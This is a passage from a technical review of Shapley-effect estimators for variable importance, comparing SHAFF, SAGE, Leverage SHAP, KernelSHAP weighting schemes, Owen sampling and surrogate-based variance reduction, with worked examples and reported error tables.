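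In the three-variable example, suppose the forest gives {X1} and {X2} frequencies of 0.3 each and the other four subsets 0.1 each. The true effects are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The table shows what the regression converges to under three ways of weighting the pairs, assuming exact subset values and an unlimited number of draws.

| Divisor for the drawn subset U | Divisor for its complement C | Average weight of {X1}, relative to k | Average weight of {X2, X3}, relative to k | Estimates for X1, X2, X3 |
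|---|---|---|---|---|
| q(U) | q(C) | 1.33 | 4 | 0.3375, 0.3375, 0.325 |
| q(U) | q(U) | 2 | 2 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 |
| q(U) + q(C) | q(U) + q(C) | 1 | 1 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 |

In the first row, the estimates for the three variables are almost equal, although X1 and X2 each have one and a half times the effect of X3. The subset {X2, X3} has three times the weight of {X1}, so the regression mostly reflects the 0.1875 that X1 adds when it joins last and gives too little weight to the 0.5625 that X1 explains alone. Pairing balances these two quantities only if the two subsets in each pair have equal weights.

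The second row uses the frequency of the drawn subset for both members of the pair. This avoids division by zero and keeps each pair balanced. But if C never occurs in the forest, the pair can enter the sample in only one way, so its average weight is k(U), half the 2k(U) it should have relative to the other pairs. This could affect a large part of the sample if many complements have zero frequency.

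The third row divides both squared errors by q(U) + q(C), the probability of drawing the pair in either order. This gives every pair that can occur the correct average weight, and the divisor is never zero for a sampled pair. Liu and colleagues study this weighting for estimators that draw a subset together with its complement, and report that several existing methods use it implicitly. They prove that no other valid weighting of the pairs has a lower leading error for a fixed sampling law and surrogate.

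They argue that the order within a pair contains no information, because drawing {X1} and adding {X2, X3} provides the same two values as drawing {X2, X3} and adding {X1}. The weighting in the second row of the table divides by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second, so the pair's weight varies threefold with the order. Averaging over the two orders removes this variation without changing the expected value, and gives the weighting in the third row, apart from a constant factor.

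Bénard and colleagues distribute SHAFF as the R and C++ package *shaff*. Their 2025 slides repeat the original formula, which does not make clear how a program should handle a complement with zero frequency. A new implementation should use q(U) + q(C), and should count a pair each time it is drawn, because the importance weights assume sampling with replacement.

The correction does not help with pairs that never appear in the forest. The defensive mixture described earlier would cover them by taking half the draws from the forest and half from the law proportional to k(U). Because the mixture limits the importance weights, the sampling error in the regression would shrink as K grew, whatever the value of nM, and the third lemma would no longer require K to grow faster than the forest. The drawback is that half the draws would make no use of the information in the forest.

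## How accurate SHAFF is with 500 draws

Bénard and colleagues tested SHAFF on simulated data, where they could calculate the true Shapley effects from formulas. With 15 variables and 500 draws, it was more accurate than two competing methods. With 100 variables, it was still more accurate than both, but its estimates were poor.

### The experiments

Bénard and colleagues measure accuracy by the sum of the absolute errors over all variables:

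summed error = sum over j of |estimated Sh(j) − true Sh(j)|

This measure counts misplaced credit twice, so an estimate that moves 0.05 of the variance from one variable to another has a summed error of 0.10. In the main experiments, noise makes up 5 percent of the output's variance, so the true effects sum to 0.95. Reporting zero for every variable would therefore give a summed error of 0.95, a useful baseline for the results below.

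Each forest has 500 trees, K is 500 before SHAFF adds the complements, and the results are averages over 30 repetitions.

**The linear test** has 3,000 observations of 15 variables. The output is a weighted sum of 11 correlated Gaussian inputs plus noise. Two other variables are exact copies of X2, and the last two are irrelevant. The copies test whether a method divides credit among interchangeable variables. They are an easier case than the slightly noisy copies in the previous section, because splitting on a copy improves a tree exactly as much as splitting on X2 itself, so the tree should split on each of the three about equally often.

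**The 100-variable test** extends the linear test with more irrelevant variables.

**The interaction test** has 10,000 observations of ten correlated Gaussian inputs and five irrelevant ones. The output is the sum of two parts and noise. The first part is 3√3 × X1 × X2 when X3 is positive and √3 × X4 × X5 when X3 is negative. The second is 3 × X6 × X7 when X8 is positive and X9 × X10 when X8 is negative. If the inputs were independent, the four products would account for 67.5, 7.5, 22.5 and 2.5 percent of the variance not due to noise, so the summed error would depend mostly on how accurately a method estimated the effects of X1, X2 and X3.

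This test includes interactions of three variables, which a forest can miss, but correlation makes them easier to find. If X1 and X2 are correlated, their product has a non-zero mean, so splitting on X3 alone separates high outputs from low ones. Splitting on a single variable does not do this for the product of three independent inputs described in the previous section.

Bénard and colleagues also ran an experiment with categorical inputs. It adds little to the comparison because they present the results only in plots, without summed errors, and the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on how SAGE performed.

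### Comparison with two other methods

One competitor is Williamson and Feng's method, which draws subsets by Shapley weight and fits a new forest for each. The other is SAGE, which draws random orderings and uses the predictions of a single forest. Bénard and colleagues give these summed errors:

| Test | SHAFF | SAGE | Williamson and Feng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 15 variables | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
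| Linear, 100 variables | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Interactions, 15 variables | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

In the linear test with 15 variables, SHAFF's average error per variable is 0.017, about a quarter of the average true effect of 0.063. That is accurate enough to distinguish a variable with an effect of 0.15 from an irrelevant one, but often not accurate enough to rank two variables with effects of 0.06 and 0.07.

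SAGE comes fairly close to SHAFF in both 15-variable tests, even though the version tested fills in unknown inputs as if they were independent of the known ones. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains that SAGE's original definition uses the conditional distribution, and that its developers proposed this shortcut because conditional sampling takes a lot of computation. The shortcut gives no credit to variables that the model does not use, so part of SAGE's measured error comes from estimating a different quantity, and sampling more orderings would not remove it. Bénard and colleagues report that SAGE is also faster than SHAFF with fewer than 500 variables.

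The result for Williamson and Feng's method needs more caution, because it shows how the method performs with few subsets rather than the best accuracy it can reach. In their simulations, Williamson and Feng drew K = 2n subsets, which would be 6,000 in the linear test and 20,000 in the interaction test. With K = 500, the variance due to sampling subsets is 12 times as large in the linear test and 40 times as large in the interaction test. However, refitting a forest takes much longer than projecting an existing one, so at equal computing time the method might have been limited to even fewer than 500 draws.

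### What the forest-guided draws contribute

SHAFF differs from Williamson and Feng's method in how it draws subsets and how it estimates their values. Bénard and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences with an ablation, an experiment that swaps one component of a method at a time. They tested each way of estimating the subset values with draws guided by the forest and with draws made without it.

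| Subset values from | Test | Draws that ignore the forest | Forest-guided draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected forest | Linear | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Projected forest | Interactions | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Refitted forests | Linear | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Refitted forests | Interactions | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Almost all of SHAFF's gain in accuracy comes from the choice of subsets. With forest-guided draws, using the projected forest instead of refitting raises the summed error by 0.02 in each test, which seems a small increase given that it avoids fitting hundreds of extra forests. With the other draws, the projected forest does as well as refitting in the linear test but clearly worse in the interaction test.

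It is less clear that the forest deserves the credit for choosing better subsets. SHAFF adds complements to its draws, and pairing alone can greatly reduce the error when inputs are correlated. To see how much, suppose that Y is the sum of 15 inputs, that every two of them have a correlation of 0.5, and that the analyst knows all the subset values exactly. The value of a subset then depends only on its size s:

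v(U) = 16s / (15 × (s+1))

A single variable explains 53 percent of the variance, and seven together explain 93 percent. The true effects are all 1/15, so the fitted scores predict only 7 percent for one variable and 47 percent for seven. These large residuals make the unpaired regression noisy. The large-sample variance formula gives a summed error of about 0.56 for KernelSHAP with 500 draws. Adding the 500 complements reduces it to about 0.22, without using a forest.

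The calculation matches the measured errors closely partly by coincidence, since the effects in the linear test are unequal and the subset values are estimates. But it shows that pairing alone could produce a reduction of this size. If the draws that ignored the forest also lacked complements, the improvement attributed to the forest in the ablation may have come mostly from pairing. Comparing forest-guided pairs with pairs drawn by Shapley weight, using the same number of evaluations for both, would settle the question.

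Another comparison also suggests that the ablation does not isolate every difference. Its refitted forests have errors of 0.56 and 0.19 when the draws do not depend on the original forest. Williamson and Feng's method also refits a forest for each subset and draws subsets in this way, yet its errors in the main comparison are 0.64 and 0.24. The two procedures probably differ in some other detail.

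### How the error changes with the number of draws

Bénard and colleagues repeated the linear test with different numbers of draws. The last column shows the summed error minus 0.09, the smallest summed error possible with this forest.

| Draws K | Summed error | Error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
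| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 3,000 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The minimum exists because SHAFF forces its estimates to sum to the share of variance that the forest explains. In the linear test, the forest explains 86 percent of the variance, so the estimates sum to 0.86. The true effects sum to 0.95, the share a perfect model would explain, so the individual errors must add up to at least 0.09. In the interaction test, the forest explains 84 percent, so the minimum is 0.11, and most of SHAFF's summed error of 0.15 is unavoidable.

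More observations or a better prediction model could recover this missing variance, but drawing more subsets cannot. An analyst can also divide the estimates by their sum and report shares of the explained variance. The shares always add up to one, but they are correct only if the forest underestimates every effect by the same proportion. That is unlikely to hold exactly, because forests often capture strong effects better than weak ones.

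The estimates in the first row of the table, at K = 10, depend partly on how the program chooses among many equally good fits. Because the total of the scores is fixed, a subset and its complement together provide only one independent equation for the scores. With 15 variables there are 14 free scores, and ten pairs cannot determine them.

With 50 or more draws, the regression normally has a unique solution. The error falls by 0.10 between 50 and 100 draws but by only 0.01 between 1,000 and 3,000, and that smaller drop may be chance with 30 repetitions. If the error above the minimum came only from sampling subsets, it would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so it would fall from 0.21 at 100 draws to about 0.04 at 3,000. The observed value at 3,000 is 0.12.

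Most of the error at 3,000 draws must therefore have another source. Errors in the forest's subset values are the obvious candidate, since they can shift credit between variables even when the total is right. Projection seems to cause little of the error, because refitting the forests improved the result by only 0.02 at K = 500. The unbalanced weighting of the complements, explained in the previous section, may also contribute.

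The 500 draws amount to about 1.5 percent of the 32,766 subsets other than the empty and full sets, or up to 3 percent if their complements are counted. For this data set, the error with 500 draws is within 0.04 of the error with 3,000. The percentage is a poor guide to accuracy on other problems, because accuracy depends on how many equations the draws provide for each score and how far the subset values depart from a sum of scores.

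### One hundred variables

SHAFF has the lowest error of the three methods in the 100-variable test, at 0.80, but this is only 16 percent better than reporting zero for every variable. SAGE (1.16) and Williamson and Feng's method (1.17) are worse than reporting zeros.

SHAFF's results might be somewhat better in use than the summed error suggests. Its average error per variable is 0.008. If the errors were spread evenly, variables with effects of 0.10 or more would still stand out clearly from the irrelevant ones, though the many small errors on irrelevant variables would add up. But if the errors fell mainly on the variables that matter, the ranking could be badly wrong. The sum doesn't show how the errors are distributed, but it is too large for the estimates to be used as an accurate breakdown of the variance.

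The difficulty comes partly from the number of unknowns. Five hundred pairs provide at most 500 equations, or about 36 per free score with 15 variables but only about five with 100. Keeping the same ratio with 100 variables would take about 3,500 draws. The extra draws would reduce the sampling error, but the forest would still have to predict well despite dozens of irrelevant variables, which compete with the useful ones at every split.

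Other tree-based methods have handled more variables, but in easier settings. Horiguchi and Pratola (2023), in *Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings*, use Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that sums many small trees and produces many plausible fits instead of one. For each fit and each variable, they draw one subset of the other variables, including each with probability one half, and then average the marginal contributions over the fits.

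One test used 500 variables and 25,000 observations. Half of the variables were irrelevant, and each of the others had a true effect of 0.004. Over 300 fits, the intervals centred around 0.004 for the relevant variables and around zero for the irrelevant ones. In smaller tests with five relevant variables among up to 200, the intervals captured the effects well for two functions but often missed them for a third, an alternating sum of products. In a five-variable version of that function, more data brought the estimates closer to the true effects.

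These results are not directly comparable with SHAFF's. The 500-variable test had 50 observations per variable, and its output was a smooth function with no interactions beyond pairs. Such a function cannot reveal a bias in Horiguchi and Pratola's average, which uses uniform draws without importance weights. With independent inputs, each of two interacting variables correctly receives half of their interaction, but each of three interacting variables receives a quarter instead of a third, because the other two are both in the drawn subset a quarter of the time.

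### Evidence from other researchers

All the error measurements for SHAFF come from its developers and use synthetic data. Their January 2025 slides report the same errors for the three tests above and add no new measurements. A search of the literature up to late 2026 found no independent numerical test of SHAFF and no published application with results.

The closest recent discussion is in *qshap*, a paper by Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) on software for boosted trees. They describe SHAFF as dependent on sampling and specific to random forests, and offer an alternative, Q-SHAP, that needs no sampling. Q-SHAP expands the squared prediction error into a part that depends on the subset predictions and a part that depends on their squares. Ordinary TreeSHAP computes the first part. For the second, Q-SHAP sums over pairs of leaves instead of subsets of variables. The number of steps for each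 tree and observation grows with L² × D², where L is the number of leaves and D is the depth of the tree. A tree with 32 leaves and a depth of five takes roughly 26,000 steps, however many variables the data set has.

A boosted model adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Jiang and colleagues calculate how much each new tree reduces the squared error left by the earlier trees, so they don't need to compare every tree with every other.

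Q-SHAP avoids the error from sampling subsets, but it does not estimate quite the same quantity as SHAFF. When an input is unknown, Q-SHAP averages over the branches, as TreeSHAP does. The result is exact for the fitted model under this rule, but the averaging can be very inaccurate when inputs are dependent. Jiang and colleagues do not report a comparison with SHAFF on correlated data, which would be informative.

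*Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (2024) tested SHAFF's two competitors, SAGE and Williamson and Feng's method, against Q-SHAP. It concluded that SAGE tends to underestimate the contributions and that Williamson and Feng's method is unstable. On health-care data with eight variables, SAGE ranked the variables much as Q-SHAP did but gave slightly smaller values. Williamson and Feng's method gave some much larger values and some negative ones. On prostate-cancer data reduced to 100 variables, SAGE's estimates summed to 0.938, slightly less than the share of variance the model explained.

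These findings broadly agree with Bénard and colleagues' ranking of the two competitors, but only weakly support it. The tests come from the developers of another rival method, and nobody knows the true effects on real data, so agreement with Q-SHAP there doesn't establish accuracy.

A fuller test of SHAFF would vary the sample size and the correlation between inputs, since both affect the forest's errors. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) varies both to test a related importance measure, with 30 data sets for each of nine combinations. Each data set has five relevant variables, a correlated stand-in for each, and irrelevant noise variables. The imperfect stand-ins would test SHAFF on near-duplicates, whereas its own experiments use exact copies.

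## Drawing all subset sizes equally often

SHAFF needs a forest to choose its subsets, but a simpler sampling law requires no information about the problem. The analyst picks a subset size from 1 to p−1, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. Christopher Musco and Teal Witter use this law in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, for the same constrained regression that KernelSHAP and SHAFF fit. They derive it from leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how much one row of data can influence a regression.

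### What a leverage score measures

Each subset U supplies one row of the regression, consisting of the value v(U) and a list of the variables in U. A row's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much its fitted value changes when v(U) changes. For example, if raising v(U) by 0.03 and refitting raises the fitted value for U by 0.01, the row has a leverage of 1/3. Many other rows can replace a row with low leverage, but none can replace a row with leverage near 1, which largely determines its own fitted value. A sample should therefore rarely miss such a row.

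In the Shapley regression, leverage is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is the weight k(U). The second reflects how well the row separates some variables from others. The total of the scores is fixed, so a row can change only the differences between scores, and its bearing on those differences is proportional to |U| × (p−|U|). This factor is largest when U contains half the variables. But k(U) has the same expression in its denominator, so the two cancel and leave

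leverage(U) = 1 / C(p,|U|)

The C(p,|U|) subsets of each size therefore have a total leverage of 1, so drawing subsets in proportion to their leverage draws each size equally often. In the three-variable example, each of the six subsets has leverage 1/3. These leverages sum to 2, the number of scores that remain free once their total is fixed.

The table compares this law with two others for 15 variables. Each entry is the share of draws with the stated number of variables.

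| Law | 1 or 14 variables | 2 or 13 | 7 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over subsets | 0.09% | 0.6% | 39% |
| KernelSHAP | 33% | 18% | 8% |
| Equal sizes | 14% | 14% | 14% |

In large samples, the sampling error of the regression depends on the squared residuals, each multiplied by k(U) and by the ratio of the subset's leverage to its sampling probability. When all sizes are drawn equally often, this ratio is the same for every subset, so the error depends on how badly the scores fit overall, regardless of which subsets they fit badly. Under the KernelSHAP law, the ratio is four times as high for a subset of seven variables as for a single variable. Under the uniform law, it is 429 times as high for a single variable as for a subset of seven.

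### The Leverage SHAP algorithm

Musco and Witter combine the law with paired sampling and never draw the same subset twice. Their algorithm, Leverage SHAP, has five steps:

1. Evaluate the full set. (The empty subset also needs an evaluation if its value is not known to be zero.)
2. Find the number c for which the sum of min(c, C(p,s)) over all sizes s equals the number of evaluations left.
3. Include each pair of complementary subsets with probability min(1, c/C(p,|U|)), independently of the other pairs.
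4. Evaluate both members of every included pair.
5. Fit the constrained regression, multiplying each squared error by k(U) and dividing it by the probability of inclusion.

In step 3, the program draws the number of pairs for each size and then picks that many different pairs at random, so it does not need a list of all the pairs.

With 15 variables and 1,000 subsets to evaluate, c is about 81. The algorithm takes all 15 single variables and their complements, because each of those sizes has fewer than 81 subsets. It takes about 81 subsets of each remaining size, which is 77 percent of the subsets of two variables and 1.3 percent of the subsets of seven.

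### The accuracy theorem

The theorem concerns the weighted squared error that the regression minimises, summed over all subsets and not only the sampled ones. The true Shapley effects give the smallest possible value of this sum. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1−δ, the scores from Leverage SHAP give a sum at most 1+ε times the smallest one, provided that the expected number of evaluations is of the order

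p × log(p/δ) + p/(ε × δ)

"Of the order" means up to a constant factor. The first term ensures that the draws determine all the scores reliably, and the second controls accuracy. For fixed ε and δ, the number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of variables.

A good fit matters less to an analyst than accurate effects, so Musco and Witter also derive a bound on the effects themselves:

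sum over j of [estimate(j) − Sh(j)]² ≤ ε × g × sum over j of Sh(j)²

Here g is the smallest weighted squared error divided by a weighted sum of squares. The squares in that sum are of the differences between the fitted values and |U| × v(full set)/p, the value that equal scores would give. On four data sets with 4 to 12 variables, the median g for SHAP values was between 0.14 and 0.40.

For Shapley effects, g can be much larger because correlated inputs often have similar effects. In the three-variable example, g is 6.75 and the right-hand side is 2.3 × ε. The proof contains a sharper bound that avoids this problem, which is ε × p/(p−1) times the smallest weighted squared error. In the example, this bound is 0.07 × ε, 33 times lower.

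### Tests against KernelSHAP

Musco and Witter estimated SHAP values for boosted trees on eight data sets, using 5 to 160 evaluations per variable and running each setting 100 times. The four smaller data sets were Iris (4 variables), California (8), Diabetes (10) and Adult (12). SHAP values can be computed exactly for trees, so the true values were known. The main comparison was with the version of KernelSHAP in the popular SHAP library, which also pairs subsets and avoids some repeats.

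The table gives 1,000 times the ratio of the summed squared error to the summed squared SHAP values, at ten evaluations per variable. It omits Iris, where that many evaluations covers every subset. The last two columns compare simpler versions that both draw pairs with replacement and differ only in the distribution they draw from.

| Data set | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP | KernelSHAP law, with repeats | Equal sizes, with repeats |
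|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Diabetes | 7.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Adult | 10.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Correlated | 11.7 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| Independent | 5.1 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| NHANES | 7.1 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Communities | 23.1 | 13.9 | 25.7 | 13.6 |

Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the SHAP library over all budgets too small to cover every subset. It had about a quarter of the library's error on the three smaller data sets in the table and about 65 percent on the four larger ones.

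Part of the advantage on the smaller data sets may come from a flaw in the library. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2025) found that version 0.46.0 does not pair subsets containing exactly half the variables, an omission that matters only when p is even. California, Diabetes and Adult all have an even number of variables, and the simple paired version of KernelSHAP beat the library on all three.

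The last two columns are therefore the better evidence about the law itself. Drawing all subset sizes equally often reduced the squared error by 4 to 25 percent on the three smaller data sets and by 38 to 47 percent on the larger ones. Pairing reduced it more, by a factor of about four or more at every budget.

### Bounds on the number of evaluations

The theorem for Leverage SHAP does not show that equal sizes need fewer evaluations than the KernelSHAP law. *Adalina*, a 2026 paper by Weida Li and colleagues, compares the two laws for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP. It asks how many evaluations keep the total error, the square root of the summed squared errors, below a tolerance τ with probability 1−δ. If the subset values stay within fixed limits, the answer has the same order under both laws:

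p × log p × log(1/δ) / τ²

Drawing size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s × (p−s)), the geometric mean of the other two laws, removes the factor log p. *Adalina* credits this law, and a bound of order p/(τ² × δ) for it, to a 2025 paper by Chen, Seshadri and colleagues that gave guarantees for the whole KernelSHAP family. *Adalina* replaces 1/δ with log(1/δ) by bounding the errors in all p effects together instead of one at a time.

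Chen and colleagues constructed a value function for which the compromise does worse than drawing all sizes equally often, by a factor of √p. But that function's values grow in proportion to p, whereas explained variance never exceeds 1.

For problems of ordinary size, the missing logarithm makes little difference. The general bound in *Adalina* for values between 0 and 1 is 4 × p × D × ln(2/δ)/τ² evaluations, where D is the sum over sizes s of 1/(s × (p−s) × probability of size s). With 15 variables, D is 6.1 for both the KernelSHAP law and equal sizes, and 5.7 for the compromise. With 100 variables, D is 10.3 for the first two and 8.1 for the compromise.

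These bounds are also far too pessimistic for setting a budget. With 15 variables, a total error below 0.1 with 95 percent probability would, by these bounds, require more than 125,000 evaluations under any of the three laws, about four times the number of subsets.

The Adalina algorithm adds an adaptive step that subtracts the mean of the sampled subset values from each value before estimating the effects. Subtracting a constant leaves the Shapley effects unchanged, but it reduces the average squared error because the error of the unbiased version depends on the size of the values. This step does not help remove the logarithm. In the three-variable example, it lowers the variance per draw, summed over the three effects, from 2.57 to 0.22. However, in the paper's tests on Shapley values, a version of unbiased KernelSHAP that subtracts an amount proportional to subset size was sometimes much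 more accurate than Adalina.

### Why repeated subsets waste evaluations

If an analyst with 15 variables draws 500 pairs from the KernelSHAP distribution, each single variable and its complement will come up about 11 times, and the sample will contain only about 315 different pairs. Drawing all sizes equally often would give about 415. If the program evaluates v afresh each time and v(U) is a fixed number, the repeats add no information. If it stores the values, repeats require no new evaluations but still affect the regression, because KernelSHAP weights each subset by the number of times it was drawn, which varies by chance.

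The table shows how much this matters in the 15-variable example from the previous section, where Y is the sum of the inputs and any two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. It gives the approximate summed error for 500 pairs, assuming exact subset values.

| Law | Repeats allowed | No repeats |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Equal sizes | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Avoiding repeated subsets nearly halves the error, while the choice of distribution over subset sizes hardly matters. Drawing all sizes equally often does slightly worse here than using the KernelSHAP distribution, which draws small subsets and their complements more often. This is because, with correlated inputs, the residuals that remain after pairing are relatively large for those subsets. The gains that Musco and Witter found for SHAP values may therefore not carry over fully to explained variance.

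The benefit of sampling without replacement depends on what share of the subsets of each size the sample covers. In Musco and Witter's tests, it made little difference on the larger data sets. On the smaller ones, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.1 to 10, and the factor grew as the budget approached the total number of subsets.

### Fixed weights

Olsen and Jullum keep drawing with replacement but remove the chance variation in the weights. Their method counts each different subset once and gives it the number of draws it would receive on average, given that it appears at all. For K unpaired draws, this weight is

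K × q(U) / [1 − (1−q(U))^K]

The denominator is the probability that U appears in the sample, so this is again an importance weight.

With 15 variables and 500 unpaired draws by the KernelSHAP law, the formula gives 5.5 for a single variable and 1.0 for a subset of seven. The actual number of draws for a single variable has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so one variable might count three times and another eight times by chance. Weighting each distinct subset by k(U) alone would be worse, because a single variable would then count 1,716 times as much as a subset of seven, even though the few sampled subsets of seven have to represent thousands of others. Olsen and Jullum found that these uncorrected weights performed poorly unless the sample contained nearly every subset.

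Their best method also pairs all subsets and, like the SHAP library, automatically includes every subset of the smallest and largest sizes when the budget allows. They tested it on SHAP values that account for dependence between inputs, using simulated data with 10 and 20 variables and wine data with 11. For the same accuracy, it needed 5 to 50 percent fewer evaluations than the SHAP library and 25 to 50 percent fewer than ordinary paired KernelSHAP.

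In the 20-variable test, which used a linear model, the researchers needed between about 2,000 and 300,000 subsets to reach accuracy they considered satisfactory. The number rose with the correlation between inputs.

Drawing with replacement until the sample contains a set number of different subsets can also take a long time. Collecting subsets in pairs, Olsen and Jullum needed about 81 million draws on average to get all 1,048,576 subsets of 20 variables, though each draw usually takes much less computation than an evaluation. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) compares this process to collecting a full set of coupons when some are much rarer than others. Its method calculates how many subsets to take from each size and then draws that many without replacement.

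Its accuracy was similar to that of Olsen and Jullum's approach. An advantage is that survey statistics provides standard errors for samples drawn this way, and these correctly shrink to zero as the sample approaches the full list. The ordinary bootstrap treats the draws as independent, so its standard errors may not shrink to zero.

### Fixing the number of draws for each size

Even when all sizes are equally likely, chance will give some sizes more draws than others. Stratified sampling removes this variation by fixing the number of draws for each size in advance. The program that Musco and Witter tested does this, although their theorem assumes that these numbers vary at random. They believe the guarantee still holds but have not proved it.

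The gain is easiest to calculate when the analyst averages marginal contributions directly. In the three-variable example, X1 adds 0.5625 to the empty subset, an average of 0.375 to a single variable, and 0.1875 to the other two variables together. These differences between sizes account for two thirds of the variance under the Shapley weights. Taking the same number of draws from each size removes that part of the variance, so an accuracy of ±0.02 needs about 113 draws instead of 338. If Y were a sum of independent inputs, a variable would add the same amount at every size, and stratifying by size would not reduce the number of draws needed.

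Giving some sizes more draws than others works better than drawing all sizes equally often. Sizes 0 and 2 each contain only one subset for X1, so one draw from each is enough, and the rest should go to size 1. In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues allocate more draws to the sizes where marginal contributions vary most, and report gains of around 30 percent on average. The analyst has to estimate this variation first, usually from a pilot run.

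### Owen sampling and its bias

Owen sampling varies the subset size less directly, using a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. For a given number t between 0 and 1, each variable other than j joins the subset with probability t, and the marginal contribution of j is averaged over the resulting subsets. Averaging again over all values of t gives the Shapley effect, because each subset U then has an overall probability equal to its target weight w(U).

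Okhrati and Lipani turned this formula into an algorithm in 2021, using a grid of evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1. Pollmann and Staudacher prove that its estimates are biased. For example, if Y is the product of three independent inputs with mean zero, an input contributes only when both of the others are present, which has probability t². The average of t² over the whole interval is 1/3, the correct effect. On a grid of 0, 0.5 and 1 the average is 0.417, and on a grid of 11 values it is 0.35. More draws at the same grid points do not reduce this error.

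The bias arises because the grid gives the end points too much weight. With 15 variables and 11 grid values, the empty subset accounts for 11.6 percent of the draws for each variable, instead of the target 6.7 percent.

Drawing t at random removes the bias, but Pollmann and Staudacher show that this is the same as drawing subsets by their Shapley weights, so drawing t first has no benefit. Random draws of t can even be less accurate than the biased version, probably because that version's even grid spreads the draws more regularly over the sizes. Pollmann and Staudacher then divide the interval into equal parts and draw one t at random from each, which is unbiased and more regular than drawing every t from the whole interval. But a given t can still produce subsets of many different sizes.

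Their recommended replacement drops t and stratifies by size directly. For each size from 0 to p, it draws the same number of subsets, then adds or removes each variable in turn. They show that its variance is never higher than that of the version that draws t at random from each part of the interval, if the number of marginal contributions at each size is close to its expected value. Each drawn subset takes p+1 evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for every variable, so the method makes less use of each evaluation than a regression does.

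*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, November 2026) goes back to using a grid of t values. It stratifies by subset size at each value of t and corrects the size probabilities with importance weights. It combines the grid points with Simpson's rule, a more accurate formula for averaging over an interval, which removes the grid bias whenever no interaction involves more than four variables. For regression problems, it uses a model's R² score as the subset value, which is close to explained variance.

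### When the subset values are estimates

All the guarantees in this section assume that the analyst can look up the exact value of v(U). Musco and Witter state that they study the estimation of Shapley values once the value function is fixed. For Shapley effects, v(U) is usually an estimate, so their theorem covers only the error from leaving subsets out, which is the B/K term in the variance A/n + B/K.

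How much this matters depends on whether the errors in different subset values are independent. Musco and Witter added independent random noise to every value. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than the SHAP library at low and moderate noise levels, but at the highest levels the two were close and the library was slightly better on some data sets. The quantity D helps explain this result, because in large samples with replacement, independent noise with the same variance in every value adds a variance proportional to D, and D is the same for the KernelSHAP law and for drawing all subset sizes equally often. Such noise averages out quickly. With 15 variables and 1,000 draws, a standard deviation of 0.05 in each v(U) adds only about 0.004 to the standard error of each effect.

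Independent noise is realistic when every evaluation uses new model runs. Evaluating a subset again then gives new information, so repeats are less wasteful. But when the subset values come from the same observations or the same forest, they share errors that do not average out. The variance that SHAFF's forest missed in the linear test was an error of this kind, and drawing all subset sizes equally often would not have reduced it.

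## Learning where to sample from a pilot run

Drawing all subset sizes equally often is a sensible rule for an analyst who knows nothing about the value function. After a hundred evaluations, the analyst could use the results to choose the remaining subsets. Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, EASE, which they derive from a formula for the error of a large family of estimators. According to the same formula, a better surrogate also reduces the error, and several recent methods mainly try to improve the surrogate.

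### Two choices determine the error

If a function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. An analyst with a surrogate h can therefore split v into h and the residual v − h, compute the Shapley values of h exactly, and use sampling only for the residual. Suppose that h equals v for the empty and full sets, which the analyst evaluates anyway. The corrected estimate is

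estimate(j) = Shapley value of j under h + (1/K) × sum over the K draws of [c(U)/q(U)] × [v(U) − h(U)]

Here c(U) is the same coefficient as in unbiased KernelSHAP, positive if U contains j and negative if it does not. The estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is poor, as long as the analyst does not fit h to the draws in the sum.

The expected squared error, added up over all p effects, is exactly V/K, where

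V = sum over j of the variance of [c(U)/q(U)] × [v(U) − h(U)]

For a given value function, V depends only on the sampling law q and the surrogate h.

Liu and colleagues prove that this formula also gives the leading part of the error for estimators that look different. Unbiased KernelSHAP corresponds to a surrogate of zero. In the original KernelSHAP and in Leverage SHAP, the surrogate is the best-fitting sum of scores. Other estimators group subsets by size and by whether they contain j, then average the values in each group. This is equivalent to using a surrogate that predicts each group's average.

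The remaining part of the error becomes negligible once K is large enough. Liu and colleagues prove that K of order p × (log p)² suffices for Leverage SHAP, and p × (log p)⁴ for KernelSHAP. These bounds hold only up to a constant factor, so we cannot tell from them whether 500 draws are enough for 15 variables.

The table gives V for the three-variable example, in which X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5.

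| Surrogate | Equal sizes | Best law based on size alone | Best law of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | 2.42 | 2.33 |
| The constant 0.625 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Sum of the members' scores | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Using the sum of scores as a surrogate reduces V about 18-fold compared with using no surrogate. Without a surrogate, the best possible sampling law reduces V by only 9 percent.

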